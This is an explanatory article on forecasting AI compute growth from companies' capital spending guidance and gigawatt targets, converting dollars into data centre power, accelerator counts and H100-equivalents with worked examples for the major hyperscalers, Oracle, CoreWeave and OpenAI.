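# Forecasting AI compute growth in 2025 and 2026 from capital spending guidance and announced gigawatt targets

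## What is being forecast, and the quantities involved

AI compute is the capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence, which the industry calls accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Forecasting AI compute growth means estimating how much of this capacity companies will add over the coming quarters or years. The research group Epoch AI, in its database *AI Chip Sales*, describes the quantity of AI chips and its growth rate as a key factor in how much research the field can do and in its ability to train and deploy models.

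For a given company and period, forecasters want to know how many megawatts of data centre capacity the company will add, how many accelerators it will buy, and how much computing power those accelerators will provide. Because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an older one, forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1.299 × 10¹⁵ in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 0.66 H100e.

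Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, double the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI uses. Nvidia's figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips values that are zero, and Epoch AI halves it because most frontier training does not use the shortcut. Mixing the two conventions introduces a factor-of-two error into a forecast. H100e also measures only the chips' rated speed, so two fleets with the same H100e total may do different amounts of work.

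### Why money and electricity stand in for chips

Companies seldom publish chip counts. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs that year, but it never confirmed whether it had. Epoch AI treats this disclosure as a rare exception. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, disclosed that it had 250,000 at the end of 2024, but it reported only its power capacity in its quarterly results for 2025. Chip makers don't consistently disclose exact sales either.

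Companies publish how much they spend, and some also publish how much electrical capacity they run. Spending is a usable proxy for compute because computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the capital cost of an AI data centre in Epoch AI's cost model, and because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat from one generation to the next. Forecasters usually convert dollars into watts and then watts into chips, because the price per chip changes much more between generations than the price per watt.

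Electrical capacity works as a proxy for compute because each accelerator has a known maximum power draw, and a site cannot run more accelerators than its power supply and cooling allow. Companies also have a financial reason to match chip purchases to available power. Epoch AI points out that GPUs cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, so a company that bought a full quarter's worth before the building was ready could have billions of dollars of hardware sitting unused in storage.

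### Capital expenditure and the companies that report it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. It includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, a large minority of Amazon's capex goes on retail infrastructure such as warehouses. The asset split is the division of capex between shorter-lived equipment and longer-lived property. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres.

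Capex guidance is a company's public statement of its expected capital spending for a coming quarter or year, usually given as a range. CoreWeave's guidance for 2026 was at one point $30 billion to $35 billion. By November it was $37 billion to $39 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Guidance does not bind the company. CoreWeave's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, classes the company's plans and objectives as forward-looking statements rather than statements of historical fact, and lists "expect", "plan" and "target" among the words that mark them.

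The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, a loose name for the biggest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Definitions vary, so totals from different sources may not be comparable. For example, Nvidia's finance chief said that the top five accounted for a little over half of the company's data centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. In earlier quarters, Nvidia had instead given a share for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to include Oracle but not Meta.

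Capex tallies usually cover the four companies other than Oracle. Tom's Hardware (2026) put their combined 2025 spending at about $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their 2026 guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $828 billion, which is the top of the same guidance with SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, added.

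A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. CoreWeave is by far the largest, ahead of Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe, and has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined. Nearly all of its business is AI compute, so forecasters don't have to subtract spending on things like warehouses from its capital spending.

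### IT power and facility power

A megawatt of data centre capacity can mean either of two things. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone: servers, network switches and the like. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, which also has to cover cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

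> facility power = IT power × PUE

Operators normally quote PUE as an average over a period, the energy the site consumed divided by the energy its computers consumed. Google's average across its data centres in 2025 was 1.09. A capacity forecast needs the peak ratio at full load, which tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has evidence about the particular site.

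A campus with 1,000 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has about 714 MW of IT power (1,000 ÷ 1.4). Epoch AI estimates that in data centres full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much power as the servers, and the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them. At those ratios, the servers would draw about 627 MW, of which about 410 MW would go to the GPUs, or roughly two fifths of the facility power. With a PUE of 1.2, the same campus would have about 833 MW of IT power.

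Companies often announce gigawatts without saying whether they mean facility power or IT power. If a forecaster reads a facility figure as IT power at a site with a PUE of 1.4, the chip estimate will be 40% too high. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power because this is standard practice among companies selling compute. It is less sure about OpenAI and gives IT power a 90% weight, partly because the other reading would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly few chips. This is reasonable, but it uses an expected chip count to interpret the power figure, so the resulting chip estimate is weaker evidence than it would be if OpenAI had stated which kind of power it meant.

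### Active, contracted and announced capacity

A company may also quote capacity that does not exist yet. Active power is capacity that is running and able to serve customers. Contracted power is capacity the company has secured by lease or other agreement, whether or not anyone has built it. CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported about 590 MW of active power and 2.9 GW of contracted power, nearly five times as much. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives figures of over 1.7 GW active and over 4.6 GW contracted a year later. Contracted power includes active power, so adding the two would count the running sites twice.

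An announced target is a public statement of capacity for some future date, whether or not contracts back it. CoreWeave's target of more than 1.85 GW of active power by the end of 2026 is one of the firmer ones, because the company has contracts for far more than that. Targets for single sites are harder to use, because large campuses open in stages and companies do not always say when each stage will run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation only in September 2027. On that schedule, a forecaster who counted the whole site from its opening date would have included most of its capacity about eighteen months early.

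### The chain from dollars to computing power

With these terms in place, the procedure is short:

> gigawatts = guided capex × AI share ÷ cost per gigawatt
>
> accelerators = gigawatts × 10⁹ ÷ watts per accelerator
>
> H100-equivalents = accelerators × rated operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The AI share is the fraction of capex that goes into AI data centres. Cost per gigawatt is the capital cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity. Watts per accelerator is the chip's own power draw plus its share of the power used by the server and network around it.

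Suppose a company forecasts capital spending of $100 billion for the year and, for illustration, 80% of it goes to AI. Epoch AI currently estimates the cost per gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, chips included, so $80 billion pays for about 2.1 GW. If every chip is an Nvidia B200 needing about 2,080 watts of IT power, that capacity holds 1.01 million of them. Each B200 is rated at about 2.5 H100s, so the year's spending buys roughly 2.6 million H100e.

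Every step is a multiplication or a division, so an error in any step carries through to the final number. Using an AI share of 70% instead of 80%, for example, lowers the result by an eighth. The cost per gigawatt must also refer to the same kind of power as the forecast. Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt of *facility* power, typically $30 billion, is lower than the cost per gigawatt of IT power. A forecaster who divided by the facility figure but treated the result as IT power would get 2.7 GW and overestimate the number of chips by more than a quarter.

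The chain contains no dates, so the forecaster has to supply them. The quarterly split spreads a year's guidance over four quarters, and the deployment lag is the time hardware takes to go from purchase to operation. For OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI allows a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. Some of the money will also have gone into land and unfinished buildings that will hold no chips until a later year. The result of the first formula is therefore better read as gigawatts paid for than as gigawatts switched on.

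### Starting from a power target

When a company states how much power it will have running by a certain date, the forecaster can skip the dollars and enter the chain at the gigawatts:

> gigawatts added = target for active power − active power at the start

CoreWeave ended 2025 with 850 MW active. Its target of more than 1.85 GW for the end of 2026 implies adding at least 1 GW over the year. The conversion into chips and H100e is then the same as before. This method doesn't require the AI share or the cost per gigawatt, which are both rather uncertain.

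For some companies, power capacity is a more natural starting point than capital spending. OpenAI rents virtually all of its compute from cloud providers, so the capital spending on those chips appears in other companies' accounts. But it has disclosed its capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided each year's additions among chip generations in proportion to Nvidia's sales mix at the time, allowing for the deployment lag, and estimated OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

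Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bills and the going rental price of a GPU. This gave 1.64 million for the same date, close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the bills gave 506,000 and the power figures gave 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power-based numbers because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, whereas estimating the year-end rate of spending from a full year's bill requires guessing how fast spending was growing.

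A company can also raise its capex guidance without raising its power target. In November 2026, CoreWeave raised its capex forecast but kept its year-end target for active power unchanged, so only a forecaster working from dollars would have raised the estimate for 2026. Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave had pulled equipment deliveries forward in the third quarter. Hardware that arrives early adds to capex at once but does no computing until there is power to run it. Capex is therefore closer to an estimate of chips bought, while active power is closer to an estimate of chips in use.

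## Reading a company's capital spending guidance

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta went into November 2026 with guidance that added up to as much as $740 billion for the year. That sum mixes unlike things. Amazon's figure covers warehouses and satellites as well as data centres, and Microsoft's includes some buildings that it rents. Oracle, which many tallies leave out, closes its financial year in a different month from the others. Before putting any of these numbers through the chain from dollars to chips, a forecaster has to estimate how much of each will buy AI equipment, meaning accelerators, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them:

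> AI equipment = headline capex × data centre share × equipment share × AI share

The data centre share excludes spending on things like warehouses. The equipment share covers the shorter-lived assets in the asset split. The AI share excludes servers that do ordinary cloud work. Here it also excludes buildings, which it included in the chain from dollars to computing power.

### Leases and cash payments

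A company that rents a data centre can account for the lease in one of two ways. Its accounts treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit, because the company will use the building for most of its useful life. An operating lease is ordinary rent. Microsoft (2026) said on its July 2026 earnings call that its capex includes finance leases but not operating leases.

Microsoft also records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter the lease begins, so a single large site can move the quarterly figure by billions. In July to September 2025, finance leases made up $11.1 billion of the company's $34.9 billion of capex, according to Converge Digest. Two quarters later they were $4.7 billion out of $31.9 billion.

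How a lease is classified depends on how long the company expects the building to last. US accounting rules class a lease as a finance lease if, among other tests, it covers the major part of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75%. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases will now count as rent. As a result, Microsoft lowered its expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, but said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. A forecaster who treated this reduction of about $15 billion as a real cut, and divided it by $38 billion per gigawatt, would have wrongly removed about 0.4 GW from the forecast.

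Amazon and Alphabet instead report the cash they pay for property and equipment during the period. A new finance lease adds nothing to that figure at the start, because the tenant pays for it over many years. Microsoft publishes both measures, and their growth rates can differ widely. In July to September 2026 its capex was $45.2 billion, up 30% on the year, while its cash payments were $39.4 billion, more than double the year before, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft attributed the gap in growth rates to the delay between receiving goods and paying for them, and to a smaller share of finance leases, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Comparisons of Microsoft's growth with Amazon's should therefore use the cash figure for both.

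### Amazon

Amazon's financial year is the calendar year. At the end of October 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, compared with $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the figure includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Citing the company's call with investors, 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that it is a cash figure and that most of it is for the cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

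In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reports purchases of property and equipment net of proceeds from sales and incentives. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus these net purchases. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so its net purchases were $210.7 billion. The same calculation gives $115.9 billion for the previous twelve months. Amazon attributes the $94.8 billion increase primarily to AI.

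AI surely accounts for more than 45% of Amazon's latest total. That would be its share if the whole increase went on AI and none of the earlier spending did, but Amazon was already building AI data centres in 2025. A better estimate starts from the large minority of spending that goes on retail infrastructure. If spending outside data centres was 30% to 40% of the 2025 total and has stayed about level in dollars, it would take up $38 billion to $51 billion of the 2026 figure, leaving roughly four fifths for data centres.

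### Microsoft

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 was the first of fiscal 2027, as Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* press release shows. The company's quarters match calendar quarters, so adding up the four that fall in a calendar year gives the total for that year.

| Calendar quarter of 2026 | Microsoft's name for it | Capex | Cash paid for property and equipment | Share of capex on short-lived assets |
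|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | FY26 Q3 | $31.9bn | $30.9bn | about two thirds |
| April–June | FY26 Q4 | $41.0bn | $35.8bn | about two thirds |
| July–September | FY27 Q1 | $45.2bn | $39.4bn | about three quarters |
| October–December | FY27 Q2 | about $52bn (implied) | | |

The last row comes from the guidance. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that calendar 2026 capex would reach about $170 billion. The first three quarters total $118.1 billion, which leaves about $52 billion for the fourth, consistent with Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion for that quarter. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, also reports that forecast. Mistaking fiscal 2026 for calendar 2026 would mean counting the second half of 2025 instead of the second half of 2026. For the summer quarter alone, that would mean using $34.9 billion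 instead of $45.2 billion.

The October figure was $5 billion lower than July's. Hood said spending in the July to September quarter was low partly because outside suppliers of computing capacity delivered late, and 格隆汇 reports that some deliveries slipped to the second half. If that means the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, which starts in January 2027, the delayed capacity will arrive after calendar 2026, which would probably explain most of the reduction.

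Higher prices also inflate the total. Microsoft's April 2026 forecast of $190 billion included about $25 billion for higher component prices. Memory and storage costs were still pushing up its equipment spending in the autumn, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Growth in Microsoft's capex therefore overstates growth in the number of machines it buys.

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta both use the calendar year. Subtracting the other three companies' figures from Fitzgerald's combined total of $740 billion leaves $205 billion as the top of Alphabet's guidance for 2026. D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment exceeded $51 billion in the third quarter.

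Alphabet's asset split covers only technical infrastructure, so a forecaster first has to subtract offices and other property from total capital spending. The categories also changed between quarters. For the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet gave about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. For the third quarter, it counted networking equipment with servers and gave 65% for the two together. That change could account for some or all of the apparent rise from 60% to 65%.

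Google's spending on TPUs counts as AI equipment, but dividing it by the price of an Nvidia server in the next step would give the wrong number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, and several times as much on TPU-related capex in total.

Meta expects to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026, according to Herrera, about twice the $72 billion it spent in 2025. For years, Meta has included the principal it repays on finance leases in its capex. A leased data centre is therefore added to Meta's figure gradually, whereas Microsoft would count the same lease all at once and Amazon would not count it at all. Neither Meta nor Amazon publishes a percentage split comparable to Alphabet's, so forecasters have to use one from the other companies.

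### Oracle

Oracle's financial year ends on 31 May, so its quarters don't line up exactly with the calendar year. Epoch AI uses the closest match, the four quarters through November. On that basis, Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in 2025.

A forecaster can approximate Oracle's calendar 2026 capex from its fiscal-year guidance by adding five twelfths of fiscal 2026 to seven twelfths of fiscal 2027. This assumes that spending is even within each fiscal year, which it isn't when capex triples. The estimate for January to May will then be too low, because those months come at the end of a fiscal year of rising spending, and the estimate for June to December will be too high, because those months come at the start of one. The errors partly cancel, but adding up actual quarters is better once Oracle has reported them.

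Oracle spends an unusually large share of its capex on computing equipment, the "vast majority" by its own account, because it leases its data centres from other companies. Its co-founder Larry Ellison has credited this approach for the speed of Oracle's expansion, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. If "vast majority" means 85% to 95%, Oracle's $35 billion of capex bought $30 billion to $33 billion of equipment. A company that also pays for its buildings and spends 60% to 70% on equipment would have bought $21 billion to $25 billion of it with the same total. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Oracle buys more Nvidia hardware than its capex alone would suggest. Some of Oracle's equipment is not for AI, however, as the company has said that AI is not behind all of its cloud growth.

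### What the asset split says about timing

Computing hardware accounts for two thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's cost model, so a company that buys buildings and equipment at the same pace should spend roughly two thirds of its data centre capex on equipment. If the share is lower, the company is probably putting up buildings before it buys the chips for them, and if it is higher, the company is filling buildings that it rents or paid for earlier.

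Microsoft was building data centers ahead of its chip purchases in the summer of 2025. About half of its $34.9 billion in capital spending, or $17.5 billion, went to short-lived assets. By the two-thirds benchmark, that much equipment needs about $8.7 billion of buildings and power systems, and Microsoft spent twice that on long-lived assets. The excess was for chips it had yet to buy. This is consistent with Hood's statement at the time, reported by CRN, that the company had been short of space and power for chips rather than chips themselves.

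A year later, capex totaled $45.2 billion, of which about three quarters, or $33.9 billion, went on short-lived assets. Spending on those assets had nearly doubled while total capex had risen by 30%, so a forecaster who relied on the total would have badly underestimated the growth in chip purchases. Higher prices probably accounted for some of the increase, though.

The more recent rise in the equipment share, from two thirds to three quarters, may be largely an accounting effect. Since July 2026, Microsoft has assumed longer building lives, which keeps some leased data centres out of its capex and so raises equipment's share of the total. The change reduced expected capex for 2026 by $15 billion. If half of that reduction fell in July to September, capex under the old rule would have been $52.7 billion and the equipment share about 64%, roughly the same as in the previous quarters. 财联社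 interprets the rise as Microsoft giving priority to infrastructure that earns revenue quickly, but the lease change could explain it without any change in priorities.

If nearly all of Alphabet's purchases were technical infrastructure, the estimate is 65% of $51 billion, or about $33 billion. That is close to the benchmark, so Alphabet appears to be buying equipment and buildings at roughly the same pace.

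Equipment spending is also the part of guidance that a company can change fastest. In July, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry overbuilt. Hood answered that CPUs and GPUs have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. She said much of the building work could be rescheduled too, but it is a smaller part of the cost. A high equipment share is therefore good evidence about chips arriving in the next few quarters but weak evidence about the year after. Buildings are better evidence about later capacity, because a company needs somewhere to put the chips.

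### Money spent on later years

This year's capex can include land, unfinished buildings, and deposits on gas turbines that may take years to arrive. A company that reports cash spending can count a deposit as soon as it pays. 鲍 reports that Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, so some of its $220 billion is presumably going into sites for chips that it will buy next year.

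Counting only the equipment share removes most of this problem, because land, buildings and turbines all count as long-lived assets. But companies may still pay for equipment in a different quarter from the one in which it arrives. In January to March 2026, Microsoft's capex excluding finance leases was $27.2 billion, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash. The extra $3.7 billion was for goods that arrived in a different quarter. These gaps should mostly cancel over a full year, unless purchases are growing quickly.

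### When one company leases capacity from another

Suppose a neocloud spends $10 billion on a site full of servers and leases it to Microsoft. If the deal is a finance lease with the same value, both companies record $10 billion of capex, and a forecaster who adds their figures together counts the site twice. If it is an operating lease, Microsoft records no capex, so a total that covers only the hyperscalers misses the site.

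Microsoft's change to building lives means that its capital spending no longer includes leases it would previously have counted. Before the change, the main risk in an industry total was double counting. Now the total has more risk of leaving capacity out, unless it includes the developers and neoclouds that own the sites.

The simplest rule is to count each asset once, at the company that bought it. If the landlord's spending is already in the total, this means subtracting the tenant's finance leases. Microsoft disclosed $10.3 billion of finance leases in its $72.9 billion of capex for the first half of 2026, so the subtraction could lower its figure by up to 14%. If the landlord is a private developer that publishes no accounts, it is better to leave the lease in, because the building may not appear in any other company's accounts.

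Rental contracts between AI companies and clouds cause a similar problem. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera. That money pays for the use of machines that already appear, or will appear, in the capex of Microsoft or its suppliers, so adding it to their capex would count the machines twice.

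Hyperscalers also buy cloud services from one another. Amazon lists Meta and Oracle among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's capex therefore understates the computing power available to it, and Amazon's rivals will use some of Amazon's equipment. This affects a forecast for a single company but not an industry total.

### From 2026 guidance to AI equipment

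The table below applies the formula to each company's guidance as of November 2026. Microsoft's equipment share is two thirds for the first half and three quarters for July to September, both from its quarterly figures, with an assumed value between the two for the last quarter. That gives $117 billion to $121 billion of the $170 billion. Microsoft needs no separate data centre share because its equipment share applies to all of its capex. The 60% to 70% equipment share for Amazon and Meta is based on Alphabet, Microsoft and the cost model. For Alphabet and Meta, the data centre share excludes the 5% to 10% of capex allowed for offices and other property.

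The AI share is the weakest assumption. None of these companies publishes it, and "short-lived" assets are not all for AI. Microsoft included ordinary processors in that category and said that customers were increasingly building on both AI and non-AI infrastructure. The range of 75% to 90% is a judgement, and moving from 75% to 90% raises every estimate by a fifth.

| Company | 2026 guidance | Data centre share | Equipment share | AI share of equipment | Estimated AI equipment |
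|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | 75–85% | 60–70% | 75–90% | $74–118bn |
| Microsoft | about $170bn | not needed | 69–71% | 75–90% | $88–109bn |
| Alphabet | up to $205bn | 90–95% | 60–65% | 75–90% | $83–114bn |
| Meta | up to $145bn | 90–95% | 60–70% | 75–90% | $59–87bn |
| Total | up to $740bn | | | | about $300–430bn |

The estimates for Alphabet and Meta use the top of their guidance. The low end of Fitzgerald's combined range is $20 billion lower, and using it would take roughly $10 billion off the total. The total excludes Oracle because its $35 billion figure covers spending in the year to November 2025. If 85% to 95% of that went to equipment, and the AI share was the same as for the other companies, Oracle bought $22 billion to $30 billion of AI equipment. Its 2026 figure is probably much higher, given how fast its capex was growing.

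Between two fifths and three fifths of the headline total therefore goes to AI equipment. To convert these amounts to gigawatts, a forecaster must divide them by the equipment cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power also includes the building, so using it here would make the capacity estimate too low.

Amazon has the largest budget and the widest range in the table. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reports, and this allows a rough check on the range. At that rate, Amazon installs about 570,000 chips a quarter. Its capex in the third quarter was $75.9 billion, of which $26 billion to $41 billion was AI equipment at the shares in the table. That is $45,000 to $72,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, which would be reasonable for Nvidia GPUs at $30,000 to $40,000 each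 plus the equipment around them. But many of Amazon's accelerators are its own Trainium chips, which probably cost it less, so the lower half of the range looks more likely. The check is only rough because the chips Amazon installs in a quarter are not necessarily the ones it pays for in that quarter.

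## Converting dollars into megawatts

Published cost estimates for a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity range from $15 billion to $60 billion. Much of that spread is because analysts define power differently, price different generations of chips, or leave out different costs.

### How analysts build up the cost

Analysts usually start from a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs. At 2,080 watts of IT power per GPU, each rack needs about 150 kW, so a gigawatt of IT power supports about 6,700 racks. To get the equipment cost, analysts multiply that number by the price of a rack plus its share of the network cost. They then add the cost of the building and its power and cooling systems.

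Epoch AI used this method to model a typical 1 GW site belonging to a US hyperscaler. It took server and network prices from public estimates by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. It took building costs from a construction index for the main US markets and added 7–10% for liquid cooling. It priced land, substations and fibre cables separately.

The model's headline result is an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt. Capex pays the upfront cost, so a forecaster shouldn't divide capex by this number. But the annual cost does offer a check on Epoch AI's upfront estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which consists of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The model spreads upfront costs over the life of the assets by charging 24% of the equipment cost and 13% of the facility cost each year:

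> $26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 = $7.8 billion a year

Electricity adds about $0.6 billion at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which brings the total to $8.4 billion. That leaves too little for maintenance, staff and taxes, so the match is only approximate. An upfront cost of $44 billion, split in similar proportions, would give about $9.6 billion a year, which is a much worse match.

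### Why Epoch AI's figure fell from $44 billion to $38 billion

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The $38 billion figure comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, as it stood in December 2026. Data centres did not become 14% cheaper in between. The older figure is per gigawatt of *server* power, which leaves out the switches between servers and the machines that manage them. IT power includes both, and is 1.14 times as large:

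> $44 billion ÷ 1.14 = $38.6 billion

The same division reduces the $30 billion of hardware to $26.3 billion and the other $14 billion to $12.3 billion, so nearly all of the apparent fall comes from the change of units.

Dividing $38 billion by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and dividing by 1.4 gives $27 billion. Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion lies between the two.

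Epoch AI has published two figures of $30 billion per gigawatt that are easy to confuse. One is the cost of hardware alone per gigawatt of server power, and the other is the cost of a whole data centre per gigawatt of facility power. At these rates, $100 billion spent on complete data centres buys 3.3 GW of facility power. The same amount spent on hardware alone buys 3.3 GW of server power, which needs 4.6 to 5.3 GW of facility power.

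Epoch AI's costs for individual sites can't confirm these figures, because Epoch AI calculates them from the same cost per watt. For example, *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a cost of $32 billion for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

### Bernstein's estimate

The research firm Bernstein, a more independent source, estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each GB200 rack accounts for about $5.9 million of that cost, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure.

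Bernstein's gigawatt appears to be facility power. $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks at $5.9 million each, which leaves 169 kW for each rack. That is 13% more than the 150 kW of IT power a rack needs, a plausible allowance for cooling and losses at an efficient site. Bernstein's electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, also matches what a site would pay if it drew one gigawatt in total all year.

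Dividing $5.9 million by 150 kW gives $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates differ more in how they divide the total. Bernstein allocates $23 billion to hardware and $17 billion to infrastructure, while Epoch AI allocates $26 billion and $12 billion. Different treatment of networking probably doesn't explain this, because Bernstein's hardware figure seems to include networking, as Epoch AI's does. In Bernstein's breakdown, GPUs are 39% of the total, networking 13%, CPUs 3% and storage 1–1.5%. These add up to about 56%, close to the 58% that Bernstein assigns to computing hardware.

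*Everything that is built around the chips*, from the brokerage Groww, allots even more to the building. An AI-ready building can account for more than $20 million of the total $30 million to $40 million per megawatt. Because estimates split similar totals differently between building and equipment, a forecaster who divides only equipment spending by a cost per gigawatt faces more uncertainty than the totals suggest.

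### Suppliers' figures and Nvidia's Rubin generation

Nvidia gave a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt on an earnings call in 2025. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of GPUs, which will cost more per rack and per gigawatt. Broadcom and AMD, which also supply AI chips, said a supplier could sell $15 billion to $20 billion into each gigawatt. That range should be compared with Bernstein's estimate of $20 billion for racks without their infrastructure.

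Vera Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. Young Liu, the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, estimated that a Rubin data centre would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimate assumes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* takes the remaining $15 billion or so to include networking.

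Bernstein also estimates infrastructure at about $15 billion per gigawatt. If both estimates refer to the same kind of power, the whole $12 billion difference between them comes from the racks, which cost about 60% more per watt in the Rubin estimate. That conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, and with its decision to use one cost for every generation. But Foxconn's number is an upper limit. Wccftech also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $8 million per Rubin rack, which would reduce the total to $43 billion.

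The table converts these estimates to billions of dollars per gigawatt of IT power. For Foxconn and Nvidia, the lower end of each range applies if they meant IT power, and the upper end if they meant facility power with the 13% overhead implied by Bernstein's numbers. Foxconn probably meant facility power, as Bernstein did, because both estimate the electricity bill at $1.3 billion.

| Estimate | Published cost per GW | Kind of power | Equipment | Everything else | Total per GW of IT power |
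|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44bn | Server | $26bn | $12bn | $39bn |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38bn | IT | $26bn | $12bn | $38bn |
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35bn | Facility (inferred) | $23bn | $17bn | $39bn |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | up to $47bn | Not stated | $32–36bn (racks only) | $15–16bn | $47–53bn |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60bn | Not stated | | | $50–68bn |

### A worked example: Alphabet in 2026

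In July 2026, Alphabet raised its capex guidance for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, with around 60% for servers, according to S&P Global (2026). At the top of the range, the simplest calculation is:

> $205 billion × 60% = $123 billion for servers
>
> $123 billion ÷ $30 billion = 4.1 GW of server power
>
> 4.1 GW × 1.14 = 4.7 GW of IT power

The other 40%, or $82 billion, gives a second estimate. At $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, that pays for buildings with room for 5.9 GW of servers, or 6.7 GW of IT power.

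These numbers suggest that Alphabet is putting up buildings for about 2 GW of equipment it has yet to buy. But its July split put networking equipment in the 40%, while Epoch AI counts it as IT hardware. If networking costs $3.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, moving it to the buildings side of Epoch AI's cost makes the servers and the buildings both come to 5.4 GW. Bernstein's 13% share implies a networking cost of about $5 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, the servers would need 5.8 GW and the buildings would provide only 4.8 GW, reversing the conclusion. The right figure is probably lower than $5 billion, because some of Bernstein's networking consists of parts inside the servers. Since the result depends on this figure, the July split can't show whether Alphabet was building ahead.

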